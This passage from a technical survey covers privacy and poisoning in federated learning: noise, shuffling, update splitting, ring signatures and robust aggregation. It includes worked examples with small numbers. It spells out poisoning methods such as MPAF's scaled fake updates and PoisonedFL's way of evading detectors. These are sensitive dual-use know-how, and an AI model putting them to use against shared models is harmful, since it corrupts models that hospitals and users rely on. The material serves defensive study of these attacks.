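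In the version that Xu and colleagues tested, each participant clips its gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit C. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every parameter. The value of ε depends on σ but not on C, while the amount of noise depends on both. With 20 participants, the matching attack gave these results:

| Noise, σ × C | Purity, newsgroups | Purity, conversations |
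|---|---|---|
| No clipping, no noise | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Clipping at 50, no noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 25 | 0.685 | 1.000 |
| 50 | 0.215–0.220 | 0.910–0.980 |
| 75 | 0.205 | 0.295 |
| 100 | 0.210–0.225 | 0.240–0.250 |

Enough noise brought the attack close to random grouping in both tests, but clipping alone made the speakers much easier to tell apart. Xu and colleagues don't explain this. Perhaps clipping keeps a few odd sentences from dominating an update, which would leave the speaker's general style more visible.

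The conversations also show that ε is a poor guide to whether a server can link updates. At the same ε of 3.1, purity was 0.910 with C = 50 and 0.240 with C = 100. The definition above protects a single record, while a fingerprint comes from habits that recur across a person's records.

Noise slows down learning. With σ at 0.5 or 1.0, training needed about three times as many rounds, each taking about four times as long, so the whole run took roughly twelve times as long. The model still reached a reasonable result. At σ = 1.5, which gives the strongest formal guarantee, the model began to get worse after 500 rounds. Athanasiou and colleagues likewise say that noise stops source inference only if it greatly reduces accuracy, because it has to hide the differences between whole datasets.

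A server can also remove some of the noise. *IntraShuffler* (Riya, Kotevska and Sun, 2026) studied systems where participants choose their own ε and report it to the server, and the server gives noisier updates less weight. The server can also use the reported ε values to train a denoiser, a model that learns from artificial examples to make noisy gradients cleaner.

The simulation had 200 participants, 20 of whom took part in each round. Linking noisy updates by cosine similarity succeeded 18% of the time without the denoiser and 76% with it. The attack searches for the nearest match within a window of several rounds, so it doesn't need every participant to take part in every round. This removes much of the doubt, left by the language-model tests, about whether linking works in systems that pick new participants each round.

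With data on household electricity use, the server could also tell what kind of household had sent an update, such as one mostly active at night. It was right 41% of the time for participants with an ε of 1 or less and 81% of the time for those with an ε above 4. Denoising doesn't break the mathematical guarantee, which holds whatever anyone does with the output afterwards, but a guarantee with an ε of 8 permits a great deal of leakage.

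### How shuffling strengthens the guarantee

Anonymity can make the same amount of noise protect privacy better. Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each sometimes gives a random answer instead of the true one. If the server sees names, Anna's answer is protected only by the chance that it is random. If a shuffler removes the names, the random answers of the other 9,999 people protect it too. The number of random yeses varies by dozens from one survey to the next, so one yes more or less is hard to notice. Researchers call this effect privacy amplification by shuffling.

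Feldman, McMillan and Talwar proved a widely used bound in *Hiding Among the Clones* (2021). If each of n participants adds enough noise for a guarantee of ε₀ on its own, the shuffled collection satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε ≤ ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) · (8·√(e^ε₀ · ln(4/δ))/√n + 8·e^ε₀/n))

With ε₀ = 1, 10,000 participants and δ = 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 0.462 and the bracket after it is 0.516, so ε is ln(1.239), or 0.21. Shuffling therefore reduces ε from 1 to 0.21 without additional noise. With 1,000 participants, ε is 0.57.

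The bound requires ε₀ to be no greater than ln(n / (16 · ln(2/δ))). For ε₀ = 1 and the same δ, this means at least about 630 participants, so the bound does not apply to 20 hospitals or to a round with a few hundred phones. Later analyses give tighter bounds, but they also need many participants. The bound covers only one round, and the privacy loss adds up over a long training run.

Shuffling can only amplify privacy that noise already provides. If all 10,000 people answer truthfully, an attacker who knows the other 9,999 answers can subtract them from the total to get Anna's. A model update is even more exposed, because it may be distinctive enough for the attacker to recognize among the shuffled updates. In the formula, ε₀ is infinite without noise, so the bound gives no guarantee. Ring signatures and mix networks don't add noise, because they leave the content of the update unchanged.

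### Splitting updates into pieces

Another way to disrupt a fingerprint is to keep any one party from seeing a whole update. MixNN, which Lebrun and colleagues introduced in 2022, places a proxy between the participants and the server. The proxy mixes layers from different participants' models, so the server might receive a model with its first layer from clinic A and its last from clinic C. Mixing doesn't change a plain average, because the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect their sum.

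Athanasiou and colleagues describe an attack that focuses on the final layer, which reflects a participant's data most strongly. The attacker averages all the other layers across participants, attaches each participant's final layer in turn, and tests each combination on a sample of the target's data. With 20 participants, there are only 20 combinations to test.

Mixing every parameter separately slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. The attacker starts from the average model and goes through the final layer one parameter at a time, keeping whichever participant's value gives the best accuracy. The final layer has 5,130 of the classifier's 1,663,370 parameters. With ten participants and 100 sample records, the attacker needs about 5.1 million predictions, which a single computer can manage.

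The remedy that Athanasiou and colleagues propose mixes single bits. Suppose three participants hold the values 12, 20 and 5 for one parameter, after scaling to whole numbers. Each sends the remainder of its value on division by 5 and by 11:

| Value | Remainder, divided by 5 | Remainder, divided by 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 2 | 15 |

A participant writes each remainder as a row of ones padded with zeros, so a remainder of 2 on division by 5 becomes 1100. The shuffler mixes everyone's bits, and the server can only count the ones. It counts 2 for division by 5 and 15 for division by 11, which give remainders of 2 and 4. The only number below 55 with those remainders is 37, the correct sum. In experiments on image classifiers, this encoding reduced source inference to random guessing without affecting the shared model's accuracy. It also increases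 traffic, in this example from 6 bits per value to 14.

Riya and colleagues combine parameter mixing with noise. Their middleware, IntraShuffler, groups participants with similar values of ε and swaps individual parameters within each group. This reduced the server's success at recognising types of household from 78% to 33%, while mixing only whole updates reduced it to 69%. The forecast error for one set of buildings was 0.393, compared with 0.392 under ordinary shuffling.

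The IntraShuffler paper argues that nobody could reassemble the updates, because a group of four participants with 10,000 parameters each allows about 10⁶⁰²¹ combinations. However, the attack by Athanasiou and colleagues fixes one parameter at a time, so it never searches all the combinations. IntraShuffler's protection comes more from the noise and from the assumption that the server has no sample of the target's data than from the number of combinations. It also needs reasonably large groups. If few participants share a value of ε, the middleware has to merge groups with different noise levels, which makes the model less accurate.

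Mixing also prevents the server from verifying ring signatures, because once a proxy has swapped layers or parameters, the updates no longer match the signed digests. The proxy would have to check the signatures before mixing, and the server would have to trust that it did.

*Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning* (Biswas, Even and colleagues, 2024) presents Shatter, which splits updates without a central proxy. It is designed for networks in which participants exchange models directly. Each participant runs several virtual nodes, which act as separate senders, and gives each one a different chunk of the model. The virtual nodes send their chunks to other participants' virtual nodes over connections that change at random every round. Every part of the model reaches another participant.

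Which chunk of an update a participant sends affects how much an attacker can reconstruct. In a preliminary test with images, Biswas and colleagues had participants send only an eighth of their parameters. Attackers could still reconstruct recognisable pictures from the eighth with the largest gradients, but the pictures they reconstructed from a random eighth were too blurred to make out.

Biswas and colleagues also tested whether a recipient could tell whose chunk it had received. They gave the recipient every participant's training data. It filled in the chunk's missing parameters from the previous round's average, then looked for the dataset that the completed model fitted best. They report that with 16 virtual nodes per participant, this attack no longer worked, and neither did attempts to reconstruct images or detect whether a record was in the training data. The model learned slightly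 better than with ordinary exchange, but the method generated more traffic.

That result is more encouraging than the 52% that Feng and colleagues measured with a tenth of each update, but the attacks differ. Feng's recipient compared fragments directly with earlier ones, which may be a more sensitive test than the fit of a mostly averaged model. Shatter also assumes that recipients don't pool their chunks. If all the recipients of one participant's chunks did so, they would have the complete model. Since Shatter doesn't disguise network traffic, someone watching the connections could still see which device sent each chunk.

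### Hiding single updates inside a sum

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't compare individual ones to identify their senders. Participants also don't need to add noise, which slows down training. Xu and colleagues name this kind of joint computation as a defence against their attack, but caution that it takes more computing power and relies on participants to follow the protocol strictly.

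The protection depends on how many honest participants are in the sum. In the example with three clinics, the masked total was 640. If clinics A and B tell the server that they contributed 40 and 180, it can subtract those numbers from the total to get clinic C's 420. A sum can also leak information about the data behind it. Riya and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers could detect whether a record was in the training data despite secure aggregation. Preventing this again requires noise, but less of it, because the noise only has to hide one person's effect on the total.

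Masks that cancel out are also awkward to combine with anonymous uploads, because a design that hides who took part would have to send the messages between participants over its anonymous network too.

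## Which fake updates a membership check stops

A valid ring signature proves that someone who knew the private key for one of the listed public keys signed exactly this update. It doesn't prove that the signer owns the key, that every key belongs to a different person, or that the update came from honest training. So how much the check helps depends on who sends the fake update.

An impostor has no listed key, so the server rejects their updates whatever they contain. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) tested such a rule with ten simulated hospitals. Its registry, a program on a blockchain, accepts the digest of an update only from an account that a trusted issuer has approved. During training, outsiders tried 385 times to approve their own accounts and submitted 15,785 digests, and the registry rejected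 every attempt. Unlike a ring signature, the registry records who sent each update, but both exclude anyone without a registered key.

A thief with a stolen key passes the check, because the signature is as valid as the owner's. When uploads carry names, an owner can search the records for uploads they never made. Ring signatures prevent this, since nobody can see which key signed. Badhib and colleagues warn that checking devices only at login misses those that attackers take over later. One alternative, continuous authentication, checks for changes in behaviour such as typing rhythm throughout a session, but it would be hard to combine with anonymity because a typing rhythm can identify the person.

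Someone who registers fifty keys can make fifty valid signatures, and the server counts them as fifty participants. The extra keys also shrink everyone else's anonymity set and can undermine checks on the server. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), participants audit the server's trusted hardware and refuse to sign the same point in its history twice. According to the paper, fake participants (Sybils) break the guarantee that the server has kept to a single history.

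A dishonest member can sign a fake update with their own key, and it will pass the membership check. A basic ring signature doesn't limit how many updates a key can sign, so one member can submit more updates than all the others combined without registering again. Linkable ring signatures prevent this by revealing when the same key has signed more than once.

### How participants get their keys

The list of keys is only as reliable as the process for adding them. In the design by Tertulino and colleagues, a hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a health ministry or licensing board. The issuer checks the documents and signs a credential with the hospital's account address, issue time and expiry date. Anyone can submit the credential to the registry, which checks the issuer's signature and adds the account to the approved list.

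An attacker can easily create a key pair, but now has to deceive or corrupt the issuer to get it approved. Tertulino and colleagues prove that no unapproved account can contribute to the model, assuming that the issuer is honest, that nobody has stolen its signing key, and that the party combining the updates follows the rules.

The issuer can revoke a credential if a hospital loses its key. Since old credentials remain visible on the blockchain, an attacker could try to undo a revocation by resubmitting one. The registry therefore accepts only credentials issued after the latest revocation. A system with ring signatures needs a similar rule, because a thief can keep using a stolen key if the server drops it from the list but still accepts signatures made with an old ring that includes it.

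A trusted key centre can issue keys instead, as in the 2022 design for phones and cars, where the centre creates every private key. Badhib and colleagues divide the cryptographic schemes in their survey into those with certificates and those without. With certificates, participants can make their own keys, and an authority certifies the public keys. In a typical certificateless scheme, the centre supplies part of each private key and the participant adds a secret, so the centre can't sign alone. With either approach, a careless centre can still register the same person many times.

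A membership check can rely on licences for hospitals because there are few hospitals and public authorities already know who they are. An app with millions of users has no official list of those users. If installing the app is enough to get a key, the membership check stops almost nobody from sending fake updates.

### Checking the device instead of the person

To address this problem in Google's 2019 system, Bonawitz and colleagues relied on the Android check described earlier. It uses remote attestation, in which a phone provides signed evidence about its hardware and software.

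This should force an attacker to add a real phone for each fake participant, instead of another copy of a simulated phone. It doesn't limit how many phones one person can use. Content farms, which Bonawitz and colleagues give as an example, could use many genuine phones. Each would pass attestation and, with ring signatures, have a valid key.

Attestation can also cover the training itself. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel's OpenFL can run training inside protected hardware on the participants' side. The server checks which code ran before it accepts the update. This prevents a participant from replacing the trained result with made-up numbers, but not from training on false records.

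### What Google and Meta have deployed

Daly and colleagues describe a system, which Google now uses for its Gboard keyboard, in which phones upload encrypted training examples instead of gradients. Protected hardware on the server decrypts the examples and trains on them. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. The server attests to the phone, so the attestation shows users what will happen to their data but doesn't show the server that the data is genuine.

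The change still limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who uploads examples can only send false text, from which the server computes the gradient, instead of sending any numbers they like as a gradient. The server also decides how often to use each upload. In a test with an English language model, it used each phone's data in at most three of 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight under the old system. These limits apply to each device, so a person with a thousand phones still has a thousand times the influence of a person with one.

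Meta uses something closer to an anonymous membership check, although for collecting statistics rather than training models. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tested on nearly 100 million Android phones. The phones connect through anonymous but authenticated channels based on Meta's Anonymous Credentials Service. Anonymous credentials generally work like the blindly signed keys described earlier, so a server can accept one without being able to identify its holder. Like a ring signature, such a credential proves that its holder passed registration, but it doesn't prove that the numbers they report are true.

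### Attacks by injected fake participants

Researchers studying poisoning used to assume that attackers would take over genuine devices. Taking over many phones is expensive because the attacker has to get past their security software or pay for access to phones that others have already infected. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, cite an estimate that attackers control only about 0.01% of participants in large deployed systems. They argue that creating fake participants would be much cheaper. Free Android emulators can run many simulated phones on one computer, all fully controlled by the attacker.

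Fake participants have no genuine data, but they do receive the shared model. In the MPAF attack, the attacker creates a useless model of the same shape, for example by filling it with random numbers. In every round, each fake participant sends

update = λ · (useless model − current shared model)

The difference points from the shared model towards the useless one, and λ is a large number that gives the update more weight in the average.

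Suppose one parameter of the shared model is 0.50 and its value in the useless model is −1.50. Ten honest participants each send a change of +0.10. One fake participant uses λ = 10 and sends 10 × (−1.50 − 0.50) = −20. The average change is (1 − 20)/11 = −1.73, so in a single round the parameter falls to −1.23, most of the way to −1.50.

Cao and Gong tested the attack with 1,000 genuine participants on two image datasets and one dataset of shopping records, with λ set to one million. When the server took a plain average of the updates, ten fake participants were enough to reduce the model to random guessing.

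They also tested the trimmed mean, which discards the k largest and k smallest values of each parameter before averaging the rest. On the shopping records, 100 fake participants reduced accuracy by 32% and 250 reduced it by 49%, even though the server was given the number of fakes and set k to match. Simpler attacks with 100 fakes, such as sending random noise, reduced accuracy by at most 4%.

A small example suggests why trimming doesn't fully protect the model. Ten honest participants send changes of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10, and one fake participant sends −1,000. With k = 1, the server discards the lowest value, −1,000, and the highest, the honest 0.10. The average of the rest is 0.050, when the honest average was 0.055. The error is small, but it adds up if the fake participant pushes the average in the same direction every round, whereas random noise varies in direction and largely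 cancels out.

Capping the size of each update also failed to stop the attack. On images of clothing, a cap combined with the trimmed mean gave an accuracy of at most 0.68 under attack, compared with 0.85 without an attack or a cap. A lower cap weakened the attack but also shrank honest updates, so the model learned less.

*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places MPAF at the simplest end of a range of attacks ordered by cost and impact. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) found that much of MPAF's effect cancels out between rounds. If one round pushes a parameter past its value in the useless model, the next round pushes it back. In a test on handwritten digits, more than 35% of an update's parameters changed direction from one round to the next.

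PoisonedFL, an attack by Xie and colleagues, picks a random direction for every parameter, up or down, and keeps it throughout training. The attacker also watches the shared model. If it isn't moving in the chosen directions, the server is probably filtering out the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller. Xie and colleagues report that the attack broke eight defences across tests on five datasets, often leaving the model no better than random guessing. The attacker needed neither genuine data nor knowledge of the defence.

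A membership check blocks these attacks only if registration keeps the fake participants out. The server sends them the shared model because it accepts them as participants. If it also gives each one a key, all their updates will carry valid ring signatures.

### Poisoning by registered hospitals

Tertulino and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on the same task, which allows a comparison between a membership check and filters that examine the updates. They divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the model tends to give survivors a higher risk than patients who died.

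In one experiment, fake hospitals trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals. This produced the following scores after 50 rounds:

| Defence | 5 fakes, 10 honest | 10 fakes, 10 honest |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Capped updates | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Median of each parameter | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
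| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Membership check, then plain average | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Filters such as Krum and FoolsGold compare updates with one another. Most of the filters worked while fake participants were in the minority but failed when they made up half of the total. The membership check worked in both cases because it does not depend on what the updates contain. It kept the model at the level it reached without an attack, even when fakes made up 60% of those trying to take part.

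The result changed when registered hospitals poisoned the training. Tertulino and colleagues had the largest of the ten hospitals reverse the outcomes in its own records from round 10 onwards. With the membership check and a plain average, the three runs ended with scores of 0.886, 0.874 and 0.480. When the two largest hospitals did this, the scores were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. Large hospitals do the most damage because the plain average gives their updates the most weight.

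Replacing the average with a median after the membership check brought the scores back to 0.894 with one dishonest hospital and 0.893 with two. The median depends only on the middle value, so two hospitals out of ten could move it only a little. The two defences support each other because the membership check keeps outsiders from becoming the majority and the median limits the damage a minority can do.

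A basic ring signature, unlike the named registry, would let one dishonest hospital submit ten signed updates, outnumbering the nine from the honest hospitals. The median would then fail much as it did against ten fakes, so the server also needs a way to limit each key to one update per round.

### Filtering updates without names

A server that can read the updates can compare them with one another without knowing who sent them. Krum, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, favours an update that has many others close to it. If there are n updates and at most b of them are bad, Krum gives each update a score:

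score = sum of squared distances to its n − b − 2 nearest neighbours

It then uses the update with the lowest score as the new model and ignores the others. Suppose seven participants each send one parameter and the server allows for two bad updates. The score then covers the three nearest neighbours:

| Update | Distances to its three nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.0093 |
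| 0.52 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.0049 |
| 0.55 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 | 0.0043 |
| 0.58 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 | 0.0049 |
| 0.60 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08 | 0.0093 |
| 3.00 (bad) | 0.10, 2.40, 2.42 | 11.63 |
| 3.10 (bad) | 0.10, 2.50, 2.52 | 12.61 |

Krum picks 0.55. It scores each update by its distance to its three nearest neighbours. The two bad updates are close to each other, but the other two neighbours of each are honest and far away.

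This works only if n is greater than 2b + 2. Here n is 7, so the server can allow for two bad updates but not three. With b = 3, Krum would score each update by its distance to only two neighbours. Three identical bad updates would each have two neighbours at distance zero, so they would score zero, and Krum would choose one of them even though they are in the minority.

Feng and colleagues use a version of Krum called FragKrum in UnlinkableDFL, their mix network, where updates arrive in fragments without sender labels. A participant collects all the fragments that cover the same part of the model and applies Krum to them, then does the same for the next part. They prove a limit on how far the chosen fragment can be from the nearest honest one:

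distance² ≤ (n − b − 2)/(n − 2b − 2) · δ²

Here δ is the largest distance between any two honest fragments. In the example above, δ is 0.10 and the fraction is 3, so a bad update can win only if it is within about 0.17 of an honest one. The guarantee weakens as b approaches its limit. With 20 updates, the maximum distance is about 1.03 times δ for one bad update and 2.24 times δ for eight.

### The anonymous poisoning test

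Feng and colleagues tested FragKrum with 20 participants, each connected to all the others, and raised the number of attackers from 0 to 10. Training lasted ten rounds. In one attack, the attackers trained on wrong labels. In another, they added random noise ten times as large as the normal variation in honest updates.

With a plain average, wrong labels made the model worse and the noise ruined it, because a few very large numbers can dominate an average. FragKrum kept accuracy close to its level without an attack for up to eight attackers, the most that the condition allows for 20 participants. It often worked with more attackers too, but failed when ten participants used wrong labels.

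The test shows that this filter can work without knowing who sent each update. But the server or participant has to set b in advance, and can't tell from an anonymous collection of updates how many are bad. The limit applies to updates rather than people, so a single attacker who sends fifty updates exceeds it, even though eight attackers who send one each do not. UnlinkableDFL discards exact duplicates, but an attacker can get round this by changing each copy slightly.

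The attacks were also fairly crude. Tertulino and colleagues tried a more flexible one, with ten fake hospitals and ten honest ones. Each fake sent the same random numbers plus its own random noise. The strength of the noise was the same for all the fakes but varied between experiments. Krum failed when the fakes sent identical updates, but worked once the updates differed even slightly. The median failed with little or no noise, and lost only some of its accuracy with a lot. An attacker who knows which filter the server uses can choose the amount of noise that defeats it.

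### Defences that need a sender's history

FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues published in 2020, is meant to catch Sybils, fake participants run by one attacker, even when they are in the majority. It assumes that Sybils have the same goal, so their updates will keep pointing in similar directions. The server adds up each participant's updates over all rounds, compares the totals by cosine similarity, and reduces the weight of participants whose totals are too similar. Using totals helps because chance differences between single updates tend to average out.

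Under full anonymity, the server can't calculate these totals. After 50 rounds with 20 updates each, it has 1,000 updates but can't identify which 50 came from the same participant. It can still look for similar updates within one round, which would catch exact copies but provide much less evidence against an attacker who varies them.

FLDetector loses its input in the same way. According to Xie and colleagues, it relies on an honest participant computing every update from the same local data, so the updates should follow a consistent pattern from round to round. Invented updates usually don't. To check this, the server has to know which updates came from the same participant.

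The server could try to rebuild each participant's series of updates by matching their content, as in the fingerprint attack. But this would break the anonymity of honest participants, and an attacker who can write any update could make theirs hard to match. Permanent pseudonyms would also restore the series, but they would make each participant's updates linkable.

Anonymity also stops a server from barring whoever sent a poisoned update. The server can reject the update, but the same member can return in the next round with another valid signature. Blacklists that work without revealing names require further cryptography.

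It is less clear how much protection a server loses without these defences, because attackers can defeat them even when updates carry names. In the hospital test, FoolsGold gave identical fakes a weight of zero and kept the AUC at 0.888 even when fakes made up 60% of participants. When five fakes added noise to their updates, those updates looked less alike than the honest hospitals' updates did, so FoolsGold reduced the honest hospitals' weight instead. By round 26 the fakes had all the weight, and the AUC fell to 0.464. The PoisonedFL attack also evades FLDetector by keeping its fake updates consistent from round to round.

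Xie and colleagues also tried to detect their own attack by looking for participants whose updates always pushed each parameter in the same direction. The attacker avoided detection by reversing a small random share of the directions in every round, which weakened the attack only slightly.

### When the server can't read single updates

With secure aggregation, the server can't even compare individual updates within one round. In the earlier example with three clinics, clinic A sent the masked number 4,100. If it had poisoned the model with a parameter of 10.0, it would have sent 5,060. The server can't tell which number comes from a poisoned update, because the masks make both look random. It sees the effect only in the final average, which rises from 0.64 to 1.60, and it can't work out which clinic caused the change.

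Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all need the individual updates, so they don't work on a masked sum. Even a cap on update size requires someone to measure each update. A participant could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that their update is within the cap without revealing it.

Protected hardware could also solve the problem, because it can read individual uploads without showing them to the server's operator. Google's new system runs Python programs on the decrypted data, so in principle a program could filter out suspicious examples before training. The operator and users would then depend on the hardware to keep the data secret, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses.

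### Readable updates and unusual participants

Designs that combine ring signatures with an anonymous network usually leave the updates readable. This is an advantage because the server can measure each update, compare it with the others and test it on its own data before including it. In FLTrust, a 2021 defence that takes the last approach, the server trains on a small set of clean examples and gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to its own. FLTrust needs no names or histories and can work even when most participants are malicious. But the server needs representative data, and Tertulino and colleagues point out that hospitals use federated learning to avoid handing over such data.

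All these checks look for unusual updates, but honest updates can be unusual too. If the Krum example also included a car that drives mostly on snow, with an honest update of 1.50, that update would score 3.52, hundreds of times higher than the update Krum selects. If the car's updates remain this unusual, Krum will never choose them and the shared model will learn nothing from its data.

The unusual car also weakens the guarantee against attackers, because the guarantee depends on how similar the honest updates are. The largest distance between honest updates rises from 0.10 to 1.00, so the limit on how far a winning bad update can be from an honest one rises from 0.17 to 1.41.

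The experiments only partly test this problem. By default, Feng and colleagues gave every participant nearly the same mix of data, which suits Krum. The hospitals in Tertulino and colleagues' study differed much more, with death rates from 0.11% to 10.5%, and the median still gave a slightly better model than the plain average. However, they scored these defences on all the hospitals' patients together, so a filter could score well even if the model worked badly for a small, unusual hospital.

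In the same study, hospitals with few deaths gained the most from joining when the server used a plain average. For three of them, the AUC on their own patients was 0.05 to 0.08 higher than with training alone. These hospitals would therefore lose the most if a filter rejected their updates as attacks. Distinctive data also makes a participant's updates easier to link, so the participants who are least protected by anonymity may also be the ones whose honest updates the server is most likely to reject.

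## Ring signatures that reveal repeat submissions or name a cheater

Krum and similar filters limit the damage that a dishonest minority can do, but a basic ring signature lets one participant submit more bad updates than these filters can tolerate. Suppose 20 hospitals have registered keys, and 19 of them send one honest update each. The last one signs 17 different poisoned updates. The server receives 36 validly signed updates, 17 of them bad. With 17 bad updates, Krum's guarantee requires a total of more than 2 × 17 + 2 = 36, so it doesn't hold.

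With 18 nearly identical poisoned updates, Krum would choose one of them, because each would have 17 near-copies as its nearest neighbours.

As with the stolen car key, capping the number of updates doesn't help. If the server accepts only the first 20, the dishonest hospital can send its 17 early and leave room for three honest ones. If the server picks 20 at random, more than nine will be poisoned on average.

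### A recent design with this weakness

*AFLBCRS* (Orabi, Emam and Fahmy, 2026) combines federated learning with ring signatures and a blockchain. Each participant signs the digest of its update, a program on the blockchain checks the signature, and the server takes a plain average of the updates that pass. The published protocol does not limit each key to one update per round.

Orabi and colleagues tested the framework on records of more than 2,500 stays in intensive care. The public dataset leaves out which hospital each stay came from, so they divided the stays into 20 groups and treated each group as a hospital. They then compared the framework with a model trained on all the records in one place:

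| | AFLBCRS | Central training |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the predictions | 0.733 | 0.785 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 |
| Audit trail | 1 | 0 |
| Overhead (lower is better) | 0.633 | 0.2 |
| Overall score | 0.898 | 0.343 |

Central training did better on both measured quantities, usefulness and overhead. The framework's lead comes entirely from privacy and the audit trail, where a system scores 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The score does not measure resistance to attack, because the evaluation included no attacks.

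The framework also lets participants change their ring for every update, which Orabi and colleagues say strengthens anonymity. As with the randomly chosen rings described earlier, this can instead weaken anonymity if the server links two updates by their content. With 20 participants and the ring size of eight that Orabi and colleagues suggest, two of a signer's rings would share fewer than three other members on average.

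### A tag for every round

The remedy for repeat submissions dates from 2004. Liu, Wei and Wong (2004), in *Linkable Spontaneous Anonymous Group Signature for Ad Hoc Groups*, introduced linkable ring signatures, which carry an extra number, the tag:

T = h^x

Here x is the signer's private key and h is a public number called the base. The same key and base always give the same tag, so anyone can find repeat submissions by comparing tags. If the base changes every round, the tags change too.

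The small group from the earlier ring signature example shows how this works. The prime is 23, exponents wrap around at 11, and the base is 3 in the first round and 4 in the second:

| Member | Private key | Public key | Tag in round one | Tag in round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 8 |

Member 2 gets the tag 13 every time she signs in round one, however many updates she sends. In round two, she gets 12.

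A cheat could avoid detection by attaching a random number instead of the real tag, so the signature has to prove that the tag comes from the signing key. It does this by adding a second value to each step of the Schnorr ring:

c(i+1) = H(m, g^s(i) · y(i)^c(i), h^s(i) · T^c(i))

The first value, R, uses the member's public key, and the second, R′, uses the tag. At the signer's own position, the response s = k − x·c makes R equal to g^k and R′ equal to h^k, but only if the same x produced both the public key and the tag.

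Suppose the message is 4 and the hash is m + R + R′, with the remainder taken on division by 11. Member 2 picks k = 4 and random responses for the others, and closes the loop as before. Her signature is c₁ = 6, s = (4, 8, 2) and T = 13. The server checks it by going round once:

| Member | Challenge | Response | R | R′ | Next challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2⁴ × 8⁶ → 1 | 3⁴ × 13⁶ → 3 | 4 + 1 + 3 → 8 |
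| 2 | 8 | 8 | 2⁸ × 9⁸ → 16 | 3⁸ × 13⁸ → 12 | 4 + 16 + 12 → 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 2² × 13¹⁰ → 18 | 3² × 13¹⁰ → 6 | 4 + 18 + 6 → 6 |

If member 2 tried to use member 3's tag, which is 2, her response would have to fit a private key of 5 in R and 7 in R′. That is possible for only one of the 11 challenges, and she can't choose her challenge. With numbers of realistic size, she has practically no chance of succeeding. The proof therefore stops members from inventing tags and from framing one another. It roughly doubles the time needed to check a signature.

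In the example with 20 hospitals, all 17 poisoned updates now carry the same tag. The server can discard them and keep the 19 honest updates. It could also keep one of the 17, since Krum can easily handle one bad update in 20.

### Choosing the base and handling repeats

Participants should calculate the base themselves by hashing the task name and round number. If two medical studies used the same keys and base, matching tags would show that someone was in both. A server could also link updates from different rounds by reusing a round number, so participants should refuse to sign for the same round number twice.

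The hash must produce the base without revealing which power of g it is. The example breaks this rule in round two, because the base is 4, which is 2². Each tag is then the square of a public key, so anyone can square the three public keys to find out who signed. Member 2's public key is 9, and 9² leaves a remainder of 12, which is her tag. VeilFL, Mishra and colleagues' recent design for anonymous participation, avoids this by hashing directly to an element of the group.

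An honest phone may send the same upload twice if it loses its connection. VeilFL gives each submission an identifier by hashing the statement the participant signs, which includes digests of the update data. If a second upload has the same identifier, the servers ignore it. If the identifier is new but the tag is the same, they exclude all uploads with that tag and record a fault. A phone that crashes and prepares a new upload with fresh random numbers would therefore look like a cheat. It can prevent this by saving the finished upload before sending it.

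Excluding every upload with a repeated tag also lets someone who steals a key block its owner's uploads. But if the server publishes the tags, the owner can calculate her own tag for any round and look for uploads she didn't make.

### What the tag costs in anonymity

A Schnorr ring signature without a tag hides its signer even from someone with unlimited computing power. Adding a tag removes that guarantee, because an attacker who could compute private keys from public ones could calculate every member's tag and see which one matches the signature's.

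Anonymity now depends on the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem. Given g, h, a public key g^x and a number T, the attacker must decide whether T equals h^x or is unrelated. In the small group, anyone can find that member 2's private key is 5 and check that 3⁵ leaves a remainder of 13. With numbers of about 256 bits, nobody knows a practical way to solve the problem on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could solve it, so a server that stored tagged updates today might later identify their senders.

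Leaked keys have the same effect. If the server gets the private key from a stolen phone, it can calculate the owner's tag for every past round and find all her updates. Participants could limit the damage by registering new keys regularly and deleting the old ones.

Tags based on lattices should resist quantum computers, but they make repeats harder to catch. In *PLATRS*, the design for blockchains mentioned earlier, the signer multiplies a public grid of numbers by a secret and adds a little noise to hide it. The noise has to be the same each time for two tags from one member to match, so the software derives it from the secret and the event that the member is signing for. But the proof shows only that the noise is small, so a member with modified software can use different noise and get a different tag.

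PLATRS deals with this by having an authority identify the signers whenever two signatures for the same event have different tags. This makes sense for an event that should have only one signature, such as using a one-time permission, but it would not work for a training round, where hundreds of honest participants sign with different tags.

### Signatures that name anyone who signs twice

With a linkable signature, the server can throw out repeat updates, but the cheater can try again in the next round. A traceable ring signature adds a penalty by revealing the name of anyone who signs twice.

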